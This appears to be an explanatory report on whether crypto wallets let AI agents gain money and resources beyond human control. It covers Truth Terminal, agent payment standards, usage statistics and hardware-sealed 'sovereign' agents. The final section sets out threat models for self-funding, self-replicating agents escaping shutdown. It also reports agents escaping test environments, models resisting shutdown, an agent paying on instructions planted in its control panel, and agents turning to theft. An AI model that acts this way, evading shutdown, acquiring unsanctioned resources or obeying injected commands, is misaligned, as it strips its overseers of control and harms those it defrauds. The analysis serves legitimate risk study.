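# Does cryptocurrency give AI agents an uncontrollable route to money and resources?

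## Who controls an AI agent's crypto wallet: the Truth Terminal case

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as making payments, towards a goal. Since 2024 developers have been letting these agents use cryptocurrency, digital money that moves without a bank over a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in sync). People disagree about whether this gives agents a route to money and resources that nobody can control. Crypto companies and their investors argue that agents need wallets to take part in the economy. Critics, including some who work in crypto, fear software that earns money, spends it and keeps running, and that no one can stop. Some academic computer scientists take that danger seriously but think a wallet by itself changes fairly little. The debate became widely known in October 2024, when a foul-mouthed chatbot called Truth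 Terminal acquired a fortune in joke tokens and the nickname "first AI millionaire".

### Keys, wallets and tokens

Whoever knows the private key to a crypto address, a long secret number, controls the money there. Wallet software generates the private key together with a public key, which lets other people send money to the owner and lets the network check the owner's payments. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a guide by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the private key to a password and the public key to an email address. The wallet stores only keys, because the coins are entries in the blockchain's ledger. To make a payment, the wallet uses the private key to digitally sign an instruction to move a given amount from one address to another. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature against the public key and, if the two match,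 update the ledger.

Cryptocurrency networks do not check who or what is paying. A person, a company and a program can all produce a valid signature, and no bank can reverse a payment or replace a lost key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility and the freedom to open accounts without identification among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. The paper is a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group.

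Many cryptocurrency owners use a custodial wallet, in which a company, often an exchange, keeps the keys and signs payments when the customer asks. The company can refuse a payment or lock the account, and the customer may lose everything if the company goes bankrupt or hackers rob it. Owners who hold their own keys avoid that dependence, but they lose their money if they lose the keys. An AI agent's developer has the same two options and can also keep the key personally and limit the software to submitting payment requests.

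The type of token also matters. A memecoin has no use or income behind it, and its price depends on attention. A stablecoin tracks a currency, usually the dollar, and most are issued by companies that can freeze them even if the holder controls the key. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and pays out money by its own rules. One could, for instance, send a fixed sum to the same address every week, and if its developers left no way to change it, the payments would continue until the money ran out.

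### Automation is not autonomy

Sellers of wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. In their survey, Allen and colleagues list this claim among the misconceptions of their field and trace it to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous if it chooses its actions from what it perceives and learns, instead of following fixed rules. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which the survey terms execution autonomy.

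How intelligent a program is does not determine how hard it is to stop. The weekly payment contract has no intelligence, yet it may be impossible to stop. A chatbot on a rented server can improvise, but whoever administers the server can turn it off. Giving the chatbot a wallet makes it no more intelligent and no harder to turn off. The wallet lets it trade and pay automatically, without a person approving each transaction. This does not require a blockchain, because agents already use conventional financial systems by program.

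The survey acknowledges that a blockchain can offer neutrality, treating an agent's payment no differently from a person's, and can make payments hard to censor. One of the survey's two editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs, so the scepticism about wallets doesn't come from hostility to crypto. An agent might still use money to buy execution autonomy, for example by renting servers that its operator cannot reach. But it would first need control of the money, and in the case that made AI wallets famous, it is possible to trace who had that control.

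### How Truth Terminal came by its money

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, was experimenting with language models for his own amusement. In March 2024, according to BeInCrypto, he launched Infinite Backrooms, a website for an endless automated conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. In a 2025 profile of Ayrey, the tech publication Pirate Wires counted about 9,000 conversations. In one of them, the two copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web.

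Ayrey then tried to train a model to talk like himself. A coding error filled the training data with moments when something he had said made Claude refuse, and the result was a crude, attention-seeking version of Ayrey that was fixated on the goatse religion. He built it on Llama 70b, a freely downloadable model, with perhaps 500 megabytes of text, according to an interview by Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project (Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). The bot began posting on X in June 2024.

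The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed the bot within weeks and negotiated with it in public. The bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security, according to Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* on the crypto news site The Defiant. On 9 July 2024 Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted. Ayrey confirmed the money had arrived, and an employee of the exchange Coinbase offered to help generate a secure wallet, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

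On 10 October 2024, an anonymous user of Pump.fun, a website for issuing tokens on the Solana blockchain, launched a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), named after a phrase in the bot's posts. Its market value (price times number of tokens) started at about $4,000. Early buyers coaxed the bot into talking about the token, and it soon posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." They also got the bot to give them a Solana address and sent nearly two million GOAT there.

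By mid-October, GOAT had a market value just under $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* describes what happened after the bot misspelled "groups" on 20 October. Traders took the error as evidence that a human was typing, and by the next day the price had fallen nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39, which valued the whole supply at $413 million. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X. The episode shows how much of the price depended on belief in the bot's independence, a belief that anyone who held GOAT had a financial reason to spread.

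GOAT then began rising again. Fortune (2024) put its market value at $722 million on 24 October, when many imitators were already appearing. According to CoinCheckup, the price peaked at $1.35 on 17 November, which gave GOAT a market value of about $1.3 billion. On 19 December, a second Fortune (2024) report put the market value at $510 million.

### Who wrote, approved, signed and switched off

The model wrote the posts. Ayrey said in October 2024 that it "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messages into its prompts. The Information also reported that the bot promoted GOAT without being prompted by him. But other people prompted it constantly. While traders were flooding the account with mentions, Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation the model produced was an advertisement for some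 token. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Blockworks called the GOAT endorsement an "apparently independent choice". It may have been independent of Ayrey, but traders who had bought the token had coaxed the bot into discussing it.

Press accounts and Ayrey's own diverge most on who approved the posts. Squiffs described an account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", although the same article later mentioned human operators. The analytics company Arkham (2024) wrote that the bot could "freely tweet autonomously". Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among the branches of text that the model generates and steers towards the more novel ones, and admitted that he was unsure where the "agent" was in this process. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that he approved the posts before they went out, and for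 that reason called the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true. He also told Pirate Wires that there are things he does not let the bot post. These accounts are consistent with his statement that the model writes everything, because choosing among drafts is not writing them, but his choices shape what the public sees. Agnew's introduction refers to "limited autonomy" to post, so Ayrey may not have vetted every item at every stage.

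Neither Ayrey nor the bot created the GOAT token. Ayrey has said so, and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page credits a Pump.fun user. The bot supplied the name and the joke. According to the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, it could not issue or trade tokens because it could produce only text and memes.

Ayrey held the keys to Truth Terminal's wallet. In an October 2024 post, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that he managed the wallet, that he would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and that its holdings would stay as they were until a transparent system of governance existed. Later that month, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* noted that the bot still could not sign transactions.

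Much of the confusion arose because the bot often posted wallet addresses, which looked like proof that it owned the wallets. But an address is public, and anyone can copy it into a post or send tokens to it without permission. By late October strangers had sent more than 300 kinds of token to the bot's wallet, most of them worthless, hoping that people watching it would notice and buy. One such gift, half the supply of a token called SCOOP, was briefly worth over $7 million on paper and fell to $4.4 million within the day.

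Ayrey also controlled the software. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024), the most sceptical of the early reports, noted that Ayrey modified the bot's code and could terminate it at any time. Protos concluded that Andreessen had in effect funded a person, who also had the legal duties that come with promoting financial assets. Ayrey's own account fits this. He told Agnew that an early version complained about being turned off whenever he had finished playing with it, and when the crypto traffic became too much, he built a filter to reduce it.

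In the survey's terms, Truth Terminal had a fair amount of intelligence autonomy in choosing its words, within the limits of Ayrey's selection, but no execution autonomy. An agent with an ordinary automated wallet can send a payment without asking, but Truth Terminal lacked even that automation, because a person had to sign every payment from its wallet.

### The foundation, the wallet and the token since

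In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the bot's intellectual property and its wallet, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). He presented it as a short-term solution and said the final goal was an autonomous entity. Pirate Wires reported that the foundation allows the AI to enter into contracts "with the help of human custodians". Control of the money thus passed from one person to several, and a financial committee now discussed with Ayrey how to manage it. The same profile credits the bot with succeeding "all on its own", which is hard to reconcile with the custodians and the filter it also describes. It also reports that the bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, which the bot could not have done because people held the keys.

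The wallet at that point contained more than 500 kinds of token with a paper value of $43 million, according to CryptoRank. Much of this could not be turned into spendable money, because selling a large share of a small memecoin destroys its price. CryptoRank judged that this would happen to most of the donated tokens. The foundation's Fartcoin, a memecoin that also grew out of the bot's posts, was easier to sell, and some of it was sold that month in a private deal in which the buyers and sellers were people.

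In a 2026 snapshot, CoinGecko put GOAT's market value at $14.1 million, 99% below its peak. At that price, the original gift of nearly two million tokens, worth up to $2.7 million in November 2024, would be worth about $28,000. The $43 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the foundation owns in late 2026. It is unclear whether Ayrey has come any closer to creating the autonomous entity he had in mind.

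Only the claim that Truth Terminal persuaded people survives scrutiny. The model could only produce text, yet it drew $50,000 from a professional investor and tokens worth millions on paper from strangers, most of whom hoped to profit from its attention. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had also got him "to take actions on its behalf" through sheer humour. An AI system without the key to a wallet can therefore still influence how money moves by persuading the person who holds it. But Ayrey remained free to refuse, and the bot could not spend anything without him.

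## Why crypto companies want AI agents to have wallets, and what those agents have done

Truth Terminal never signed a payment, but on 8 November 2024, within a month of GOAT's launch, the crypto exchange Coinbase released tools for building agents that could. The tools, called AgentKit, connect a language model to a wallet so that the model can send money, swap tokens and use smart contracts. A heading in Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) read "Every AI Agent Deserves a Wallet". Most of the arguments for that slogan came later, from Coinbase, venture capitalists and crypto writers.

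### The case for wallets

Banks must check their customers' identities, and software has no identity documents. According to FinTech Weekly (2026), Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, argued in a post on X on 9 March 2026 that agents cannot satisfy banks' "know your customer" rules, whereas anyone can generate a private key without proving an identity. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he wrote. Kennedy (2026), in *When AI agents start making payments*, thought this statement should give the payments industry pause. In another post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots*, Armstrong added that agents can't wait three days for a bank transfer, and predicted that they will eventually make far more transactions per day than all humans combined.

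The second argument is cost. An agent may need to buy a single web search, database lookup or answer from a better model, each priced at a few cents or less. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about $0.30. When Coinbase launched its payment standard in 2025, *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) put the fee on newer blockchains at about one cent. *Agentic payments from the ground up*, from the card company Visa, also says that the economics of traditional payments begin to break down at such small sums.

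The third argument is that blockchains are neutral. Reppel and his co-authors, all at Coinbase, name humans, scripts and AI agents as possible payers. No bank's fraud department has to decide whether to accept a piece of software as a customer. a16z's crypto arm made a similar argument in December 2024, when it listed wallets for AI agents among its big ideas for the coming year.

Armstrong's identity argument is weak for agents that work for someone, because the agent can use that person's account and the person can pass the bank's checks. Ang (2026) reported in *Who's trading your crypto?* that more than 150,000 customers of the US brokerage Robinhood had opened accounts for trading agents by late September 2026. The card networks are also building ways for agents to make payments. The argument is strong only for agents that no identifiable person is willing to take responsibility for,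 and those are the agents critics fear most.

The cost argument is stronger, though nobody has measured the advantage properly. People have tried to sell web pages for pennies since the 1990s and failed. Allen and colleagues attribute this less to the payment systems than to the buyers, who find it tiring to decide whether an article is worth three cents. An agent can decide instantly, within a budget its owner sets, which may remove this obstacle. Allen and colleagues consider crypto promising for agents because its fees are low and it does not assume a human account holder. But they note that it is little used for payments generally, and they ask the industry to quantify its benefits over centralised systems, since so far the industry has mainly shown that agents can pay this way.

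Bankless, a crypto newsletter and podcast, has published a more radical version of the case. An always-on agent wakes at intervals to look for work and act, and its owner pays for the model's computation each time. In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Christopher (2026) asked whether such an agent could earn enough to cover its own bills. He was writing about the Automaton, an agent template whose loop stops when its wallet is empty. An agent that covered its own bills would no longer need its owner's money, whereas Coinbase's arguments are about how an agent spends that money.

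Christopher cited an objection from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who said that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI and that Ethereum should supply guardrails instead. He also cited the developer Nader Dabit, who replied that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments. Christopher wanted more experiments of this kind in controlled settings, but called it "somewhat concerning" to make survival the design goal when models already try to avoid being turned off.

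Most of these advocates stand to gain if agents adopt crypto. The AgentKit announcement carries a disclaimer that Coinbase may have a significant financial interest in the assets and projects it discusses. Coinbase also incubated Base, the blockchain that carries much of the agent traffic. In CUNY's *Coinbase and Cloudflare launch x402 Foundation to develop AI payment ecosystem* (2025), the Morningstar analyst Michael Miller described the payment standard as part of Coinbase's attempt to depend less on trading fees. a16z invested early in Coinbase. The Bankless essay lists a crypto research newsletter as its sponsor. These interests are a reason to check the advocates' arguments against what agents have done, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

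### The token boom of 2024–25

Investors put money into the idea well before agents were buying much. In October 2024 the programmer Shaw Walters launched ai16z, a fund whose name parodied a16z, on a Solana website where people pool crypto to invest. An AI agent modelled on Marc Andreessen was supposed to manage the fund, taking tips from token holders and giving more weight to those whose earlier tips had done better. Walters and his collaborators also released Eliza, later called ElizaOS, a free framework for connecting a language model to social media accounts, a memory and a wallet. Other developers used it to build agents unrelated to the fund.

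Buyers of the ai16z token got a claim on the pool, whose assets were worth a small fraction of the token's market value. They did not own the framework, which anyone could copy for free. The token peaked at nearly $2.50 on 2 January 2025, which valued the supply at roughly $2.5 billion. Later that month the project was renamed ElizaOS after a16z objected to the old name. By early April the token had fallen more than 90% from its peak.

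Virtuals Protocol, which operates on Base, let anyone launch an agent together with a token. People bought these tokens with another token, VIRTUAL, so each new agent added to the demand for VIRTUAL. Virtuals advertised this as co-ownership of agents. Buyers could trade the tokens, whose price might rise if revenue from the agent was used to buy tokens back, but they got no shares in a company and no key to the agent's wallet. VIRTUAL peaked at about $5 on 2 January 2025, with a market value of around $5 billion, and traded at about 50 cents in early April.

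ElizaOS did make it much easier to give a model a wallet. But the prices reflected what traders expected other traders to pay, as they had with GOAT, so they are not evidence that agents were earning money or needed wallets to earn it.

### How an agent pays through x402

Coinbase's payment standard, x402, makes a more modest promise and is easier to test. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers set aside for payments and which then lay almost unused for decades. In May 2025 Reppel and his co-authors described the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

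1. The agent requests a resource from a server, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to pay that sum, usually in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A go-between called a facilitator, which may be Coinbase, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
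6. The server sends the data.

No person has to approve anything between the first step and the last. The agent needs only a wallet with money in it, not an account with the seller or a card number. That money usually comes from a person. Grigera Naón (2026) explained in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that a developer typically loads the wallet with stablecoins as an allowance, and the agent draws on it as it works.

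Reppel and his co-authors wrote that this "isn't mere automation—it's economic autonomy for software." It is still automation in Allen and colleagues' terms, because x402 removes only the approval step.

Coinbase's own products have moved towards giving users more control. In February 2026 it introduced Agentic Wallets, which PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes as a quick way to equip agents to spend, earn and trade. On 11 June it launched Coinbase for Agents, which connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to a customer's existing Coinbase account. The customer can confine the agent to a separate portfolio or let it use the main account. According to *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026), the agent may offer a single recommendation, trade once a day for a week, or pursue an investment thesis on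 its own.

In its launch post, Coinbase compared this to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account. The separate portfolio did limit what an agent could reach, but Coinbase had yet to add exact rules on trade size and spending, which it said were coming "soon". It introduced new controls in November, as PYMNTS reported on the 11th in *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Customers can now set trading limits and choose which products an agent may use, and Coinbase's servers enforce those choices, according to Bulusu's *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (2026). Server enforcement matters because a limit written into the agent's instructions fails if the model doesn't follow it, whereas a server can refuse the order regardless.

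Some products have also gone back to requiring a person's approval. Coinbase's plugin for ChatGPT requires the customer to approve every order, while a separate connection trades without approval, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin*. All of this happens inside an account that a customer opened by passing identity checks, and Coinbase monitors the payments. Coinbase's chief executive says agents can't open bank accounts, but the company now sells something quite similar that agents can use in the customer's name.

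Coinbase no longer has sole charge of x402. A foundation with 40 members took over the standard in July 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it. The members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, so the conventional payments industry is now involved too.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Grigera Naón reported figures from the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, which counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. The typical time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, and about 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days. Chainalysis took this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work, and its head of research, Eric Jardine,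 expects exponential growth.

However, a payment record does not show what made the payment. A scheduled script, or a company paying itself to inflate its activity figures, can follow the same six steps as an AI agent and leave the same record. Blockchains treat people and programs alike, which is one of their selling points but also makes their statistics hard to interpret.

The analytics company TRM Labs tried to separate these cases in *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026). It counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements across three blockchains since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each. It then excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total, that looked like commerce.

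Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The looser one counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. About $150,000 of the screened commerce (0.6%) passed the stricter test, and about $1.9 million (7.5%) passed the looser one. The higher figure is less than 4% of all the money that went through x402. Hodge put current spending by apparent agents at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, and found that their number had fallen since a peak in mid-2026.

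TRM's tests probably miss some agents. As Hodge acknowledges, an agent that buys the same data from one seller at a fixed price looks like a script under both tests. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, regard identical tiny payments as normal for a genuine agent. They therefore checked whether the money ever left the group of wallets it came from, rather than trying to tell agents from scripts.

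Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, which could be a deliberate attempt to inflate activity or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any cluster the researchers could identify. The total value of independent payments lies somewhere between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue, and $20.3 million.

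They also calculated what it would cost to fake the entire count. The network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, which the facilitators paid. That is roughly a quarter of a cent per payment, which supports the industry's claim about cost. It also means that someone who wants to look popular can generate millions of payments for almost nothing. One would expect quick spending and repeated deposits, the patterns that encouraged Chainalysis, from a company topping up its own wallets as well as from developers with real work to do.

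There also seem to be few active sellers. In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue contained 25,163 offers payable on Base, but these listed only 811 distinct payment recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Other counts vary depending on which transactions they exclude. OpenZeppelin cites a figure from the investment firm Keyrock of $73 million in 176 million transactions up to April 2026, and attributes all of it to AI agents. Visa's adjusted figure for x402 is about $15 million. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* reports that Noah Levine, a partner at a16z, put agents' payments over 30 days at about $1.6 million after removing trades that people make with themselves, against a published claim of $24 million. His correction is more credible because his firm would gain from the larger figure.

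By any of these counts the sums are small, and most x402 traffic shows no sign of coming from AI agents. This could change quickly because the technology works, but the payments so far don't show that a machine economy is thriving or that agents are building up fortunes through it.

### Two agents that lost money

Agents with access to money have nevertheless lost some of it. aixbt, an agent launched through Virtuals, posts commentary about crypto markets on X. In March 2025 a wallet connected to it sent about 55 ether, then worth a little over $100,000, to a stranger. Many people on X assumed someone had talked the model into paying. The agent's maintainer, who posts as rxbt, said an intruder had got into the operators' control panel and placed instructions there, and that nobody had manipulated the AI itself.

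The maintainer knew the system best but also had a reason to defend the model. The two versions may differ less than they seem to. Even in the maintainer's version, the agent still made a payment that its operators did not want, because the instruction came through a channel it treated as theirs. The failure was in the security around the agent, and a more capable model might not have prevented the payment.

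The AI agent Lobstar Wilde lost its money without anyone hacking it. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a wallet, and admirers had sent it some of a memecoin named after it. In February 2026, a user on X asked it for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth roughly $300, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent instead sent all of its memecoins, about 52 million, or around 5% of the supply.

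Accounts differ on how much the agent meant to send. The agent mentioned four dollars in its own post, while others inferred that it meant to send 4 SOL's worth of the memecoin and got the number wrong by a factor of a thousand. Estimates of the loss range from about $250,000 to more than $440,000. Both are paper values, and the recipient reportedly sold the tokens for only about $40,000. Pash blamed a restart that had wiped the agent's memory of what was in its wallet.

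One agent obeyed the wrong person, and the other made a mistake that nobody could reverse. A bank might have held either payment for review, and a spending cap like the one Coinbase added in November 2026 could have stopped both. These are good reasons to be careful about giving an agent a large balance. But neither agent was resisting its operators, and aixbt's maintainers could pause the system and move the remaining funds once they noticed. The harm came from too little control when the payments were made, which is a different problem from being unable to stop an agent afterwards.

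An episode in September 2026 comes closer to that second problem. Ang reports, citing the research lab Transluce, that AI agents repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September, during a period when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments.

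## AI agents that hold their own keys, and the argument that they could escape control

Most of the agents described so far spend from wallets that a person or company set up and can empty. The idea of a machine that owns its money is older than today's language models. In 2013 the Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn imagined driverless taxis that belong to nobody, collect fares, pay for their own fuel and repairs, and put the surplus towards more taxis. The same year Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, wrote about autonomous corporations in which software would hold the funds and replace the managers. In 2016 terra0, an art project started by students in Berlin, proposed a forest that would sell licences to cut its own timber through a smart contract and eventually buy its own land. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami,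 2024) describes a small working version of the idea, a contract that copies itself, which the researchers ran in 2022 on a test network where the coins have no value. They wanted to make artificial agents that live for themselves rather than serve as tools for humans.

### What "provably sovereign" means

A developer who gives an agent a wallet has usually had access to the private key and cannot prove that they kept no copy. A trusted execution environment can address this problem. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or change. Software inside the sealed area generates the key and never exports it. The chip also signs a certificate containing a fingerprint of the code it is running, which anyone can compare with the fingerprint of the published code. If the two match and the code has no way to export the key, there is good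 evidence that no person holds it. Such an agent is called "provably sovereign", meaning that no person can sign in its place.

TEE_HEE, a bot on X, demonstrated this in 2024. Its makers came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project linked to the crypto research firm Flashbots. Nous Research presented the bot as an answer to accounts like Truth Terminal, whose followers had to take the operator's word about who was posting. The sealed area generated the password to the bot's X account and the key to its Ethereum address. After seven days, the software would reveal the account's credentials to the administrators so they could recover the account.

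*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes the achievement narrowly, as ensuring that no developer could act as the agent during the run. TEE_HEE's makers could still stop it, and wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it". The language model ran outside the sealed area. TEE_HEE sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, and its makers trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. A dishonest provider could have changed what the bot wrote without needing its password.

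Allen and colleagues point out that users must also trust that the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its secret key, and that attackers may find flaws in the hardware. The machine's operator may also be able to interrupt the program and restore an earlier state, which erases whatever the agent has recorded since. Defences against this exist, but developers often combine them badly with blockchains.

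Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong of the computing network Phala launched in 2024, extended the idea from one agent to a breeding population. Its agents held their own wallets and issued tokens to pay for their computing. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "children" once the total possible supply of its token was valued at $500,000. Holders of the parent's token voted on the children's traits and activities, while unsuccessful agents died out. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, cite observations that some lineages survived and others went extinct, that agents exploited quirks of the platform, and that descendants diverged in behavior.

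*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) overstates the independence of Spore.fun's agents when it uses them as its example of agents that run "with no human able to reach in and stop them". People bought the tokens that kept the agents solvent and voted on their offspring, and somebody owned the machines they ran on. Sealed chips protected the agents' keys from their developers, but the agents still needed customers and electricity.

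### Five premises

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, take the possibility more seriously than most academics. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that pays for and keeps up its own operation without continuing human involvement, and they expect such systems soon. The argument for worrying about them has five premises:

1. An agent can hold money that nobody can freeze.
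2. Money buys it computing power and human help without identity checks.
3. It can earn more than it costs to run.
4. It can outlast attempts to shut it down.
5. It may seek resources its makers did not intend.

If the first four claims are true, an agent could escape, and if the fifth is also true, it could escape by accident. If the fifth is false, people could still release such an agent on purpose, and Qu and colleagues expect some people to do so for profit, as an experiment or out of malice.

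The first two premises depend mostly on outside institutions, such as stablecoin issuers, exchanges and hosting companies. Some of the necessary services already exist. Venice.ai sells access to language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and the site RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, accepts that agents with crypto wallets could transact under pseudonyms beyond the usual points of control. The other three premises depend more on what agents can do and are inclined to do, and there is some evidence on each.

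### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues give a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a week, an agent funds itself if

*expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + server rental + transaction fees + failed attempts*

In an example with invented numbers, an agent sells market reports for $5 each. Every week it spends $60 on running its model, $10 on data, $15 on a server, $1 on transaction fees and $14 on redoing work that went wrong, a total of $100. With an average of 16 buyers a week, it earns $80 and loses $20, so savings of $200 last ten weeks. Even if it made no mistakes, it would still lose $6 a week. With an average of 21 buyers, it would earn $105 a week and could, on average, keep going indefinitely.

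Few people have measured both the income and the costs of a real agent. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, before costs. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, in which the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. The test dates from October 2025 and agents have improved a lot since, so it is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

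More recent results are mixed. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that ran for months on their own budgets. One agent, sami, compiled its essays into a short book and put it on sale. In mid-June 2026, on day 85, a stranger bought it for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned outside tasks the researchers assigned. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, so the sale would pay for about five hours. But the project was an experiment in artificial life, and an agent built to make money might do far better.

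Agents are also careless buyers. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026), sellers sometimes asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. An agent this easy to overcharge needs a wide profit margin to stay solvent, especially once sellers learn to exploit it.

Competition could also erode an agent's profits. According to StationLM's summary of a podcast, the crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi discussed Automaton, the agent template that stops when its wallet is empty, and expected that a standard copy told only to make money would try what thousands of others had already tried. If anyone can launch the same agent, any one copy is unlikely to stay profitable for long. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything or profitable all the time. They argue that it could survive on one narrow line of work, and that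 falling computing costs will make more kinds of work profitable.

An agent could also meet the condition with stolen money instead of honest revenue. Qureshi told Bankless that agents' advantage over people lies in crime, such as scams and hacking. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine had made a similar point half in jest in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025), calling theft a great answer for a superintelligent AI asked how to make money. A single large theft could cover years of running costs, so evidence that agents are poor freelancers is only partly reassuring. Qu and colleagues worry that even an agent released for a harmless purpose could drift into illegal work if that kept paying better.

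### Can it outlast a shutdown?

Suppose the agent in the example finds its 21 buyers and saves $10,000, but runs on one rented server. If the hosting company switches the server off, the agent stops, and the $10,000 stays on the blockchain with no program running that could spend it. Qu and colleagues therefore treat self-funding as only the second of four levels of independence. At the third level, an agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change.

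Under Qu and colleagues' condition, copying helps only if new working copies appear faster than others take copies down. If hosts remove five copies a day and the agents start four, the population shrinks, however much money it has. An average rate can also make copies look safer than they are, because if they all depend on one model provider, that provider can stop every copy at once.

The developer's wish for profit may leave the copies with another weakness. Copies could each keep their own earnings, share one wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first. If the wallet is shared, the developer could cut off the copies' funds by withdrawing the money.

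Hu and Fangting imagine agents that outlive their owners, in a work of speculative design that includes a fictional technical standard dated 2035. They write that an agent on a blockchain can only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money. Such a revival is plausible for a smart contract, because its code is stored on the blockchain. An agent built on a language model also needs someone's hardware to run the model, and that hardware may no longer exist by then.

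Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether someone released them to persist or they escaped from a test environment and copied themselves. They consider the potential harm severe and ask what could detect and stop such agents where no single party has the power to intervene. In the replication research they cite, models could already make a live copy of themselves on the same machine. On outside infrastructure, models managed many of the steps, such as renting servers and writing programs that spread, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the survey notes that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. The failures therefore don't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail.

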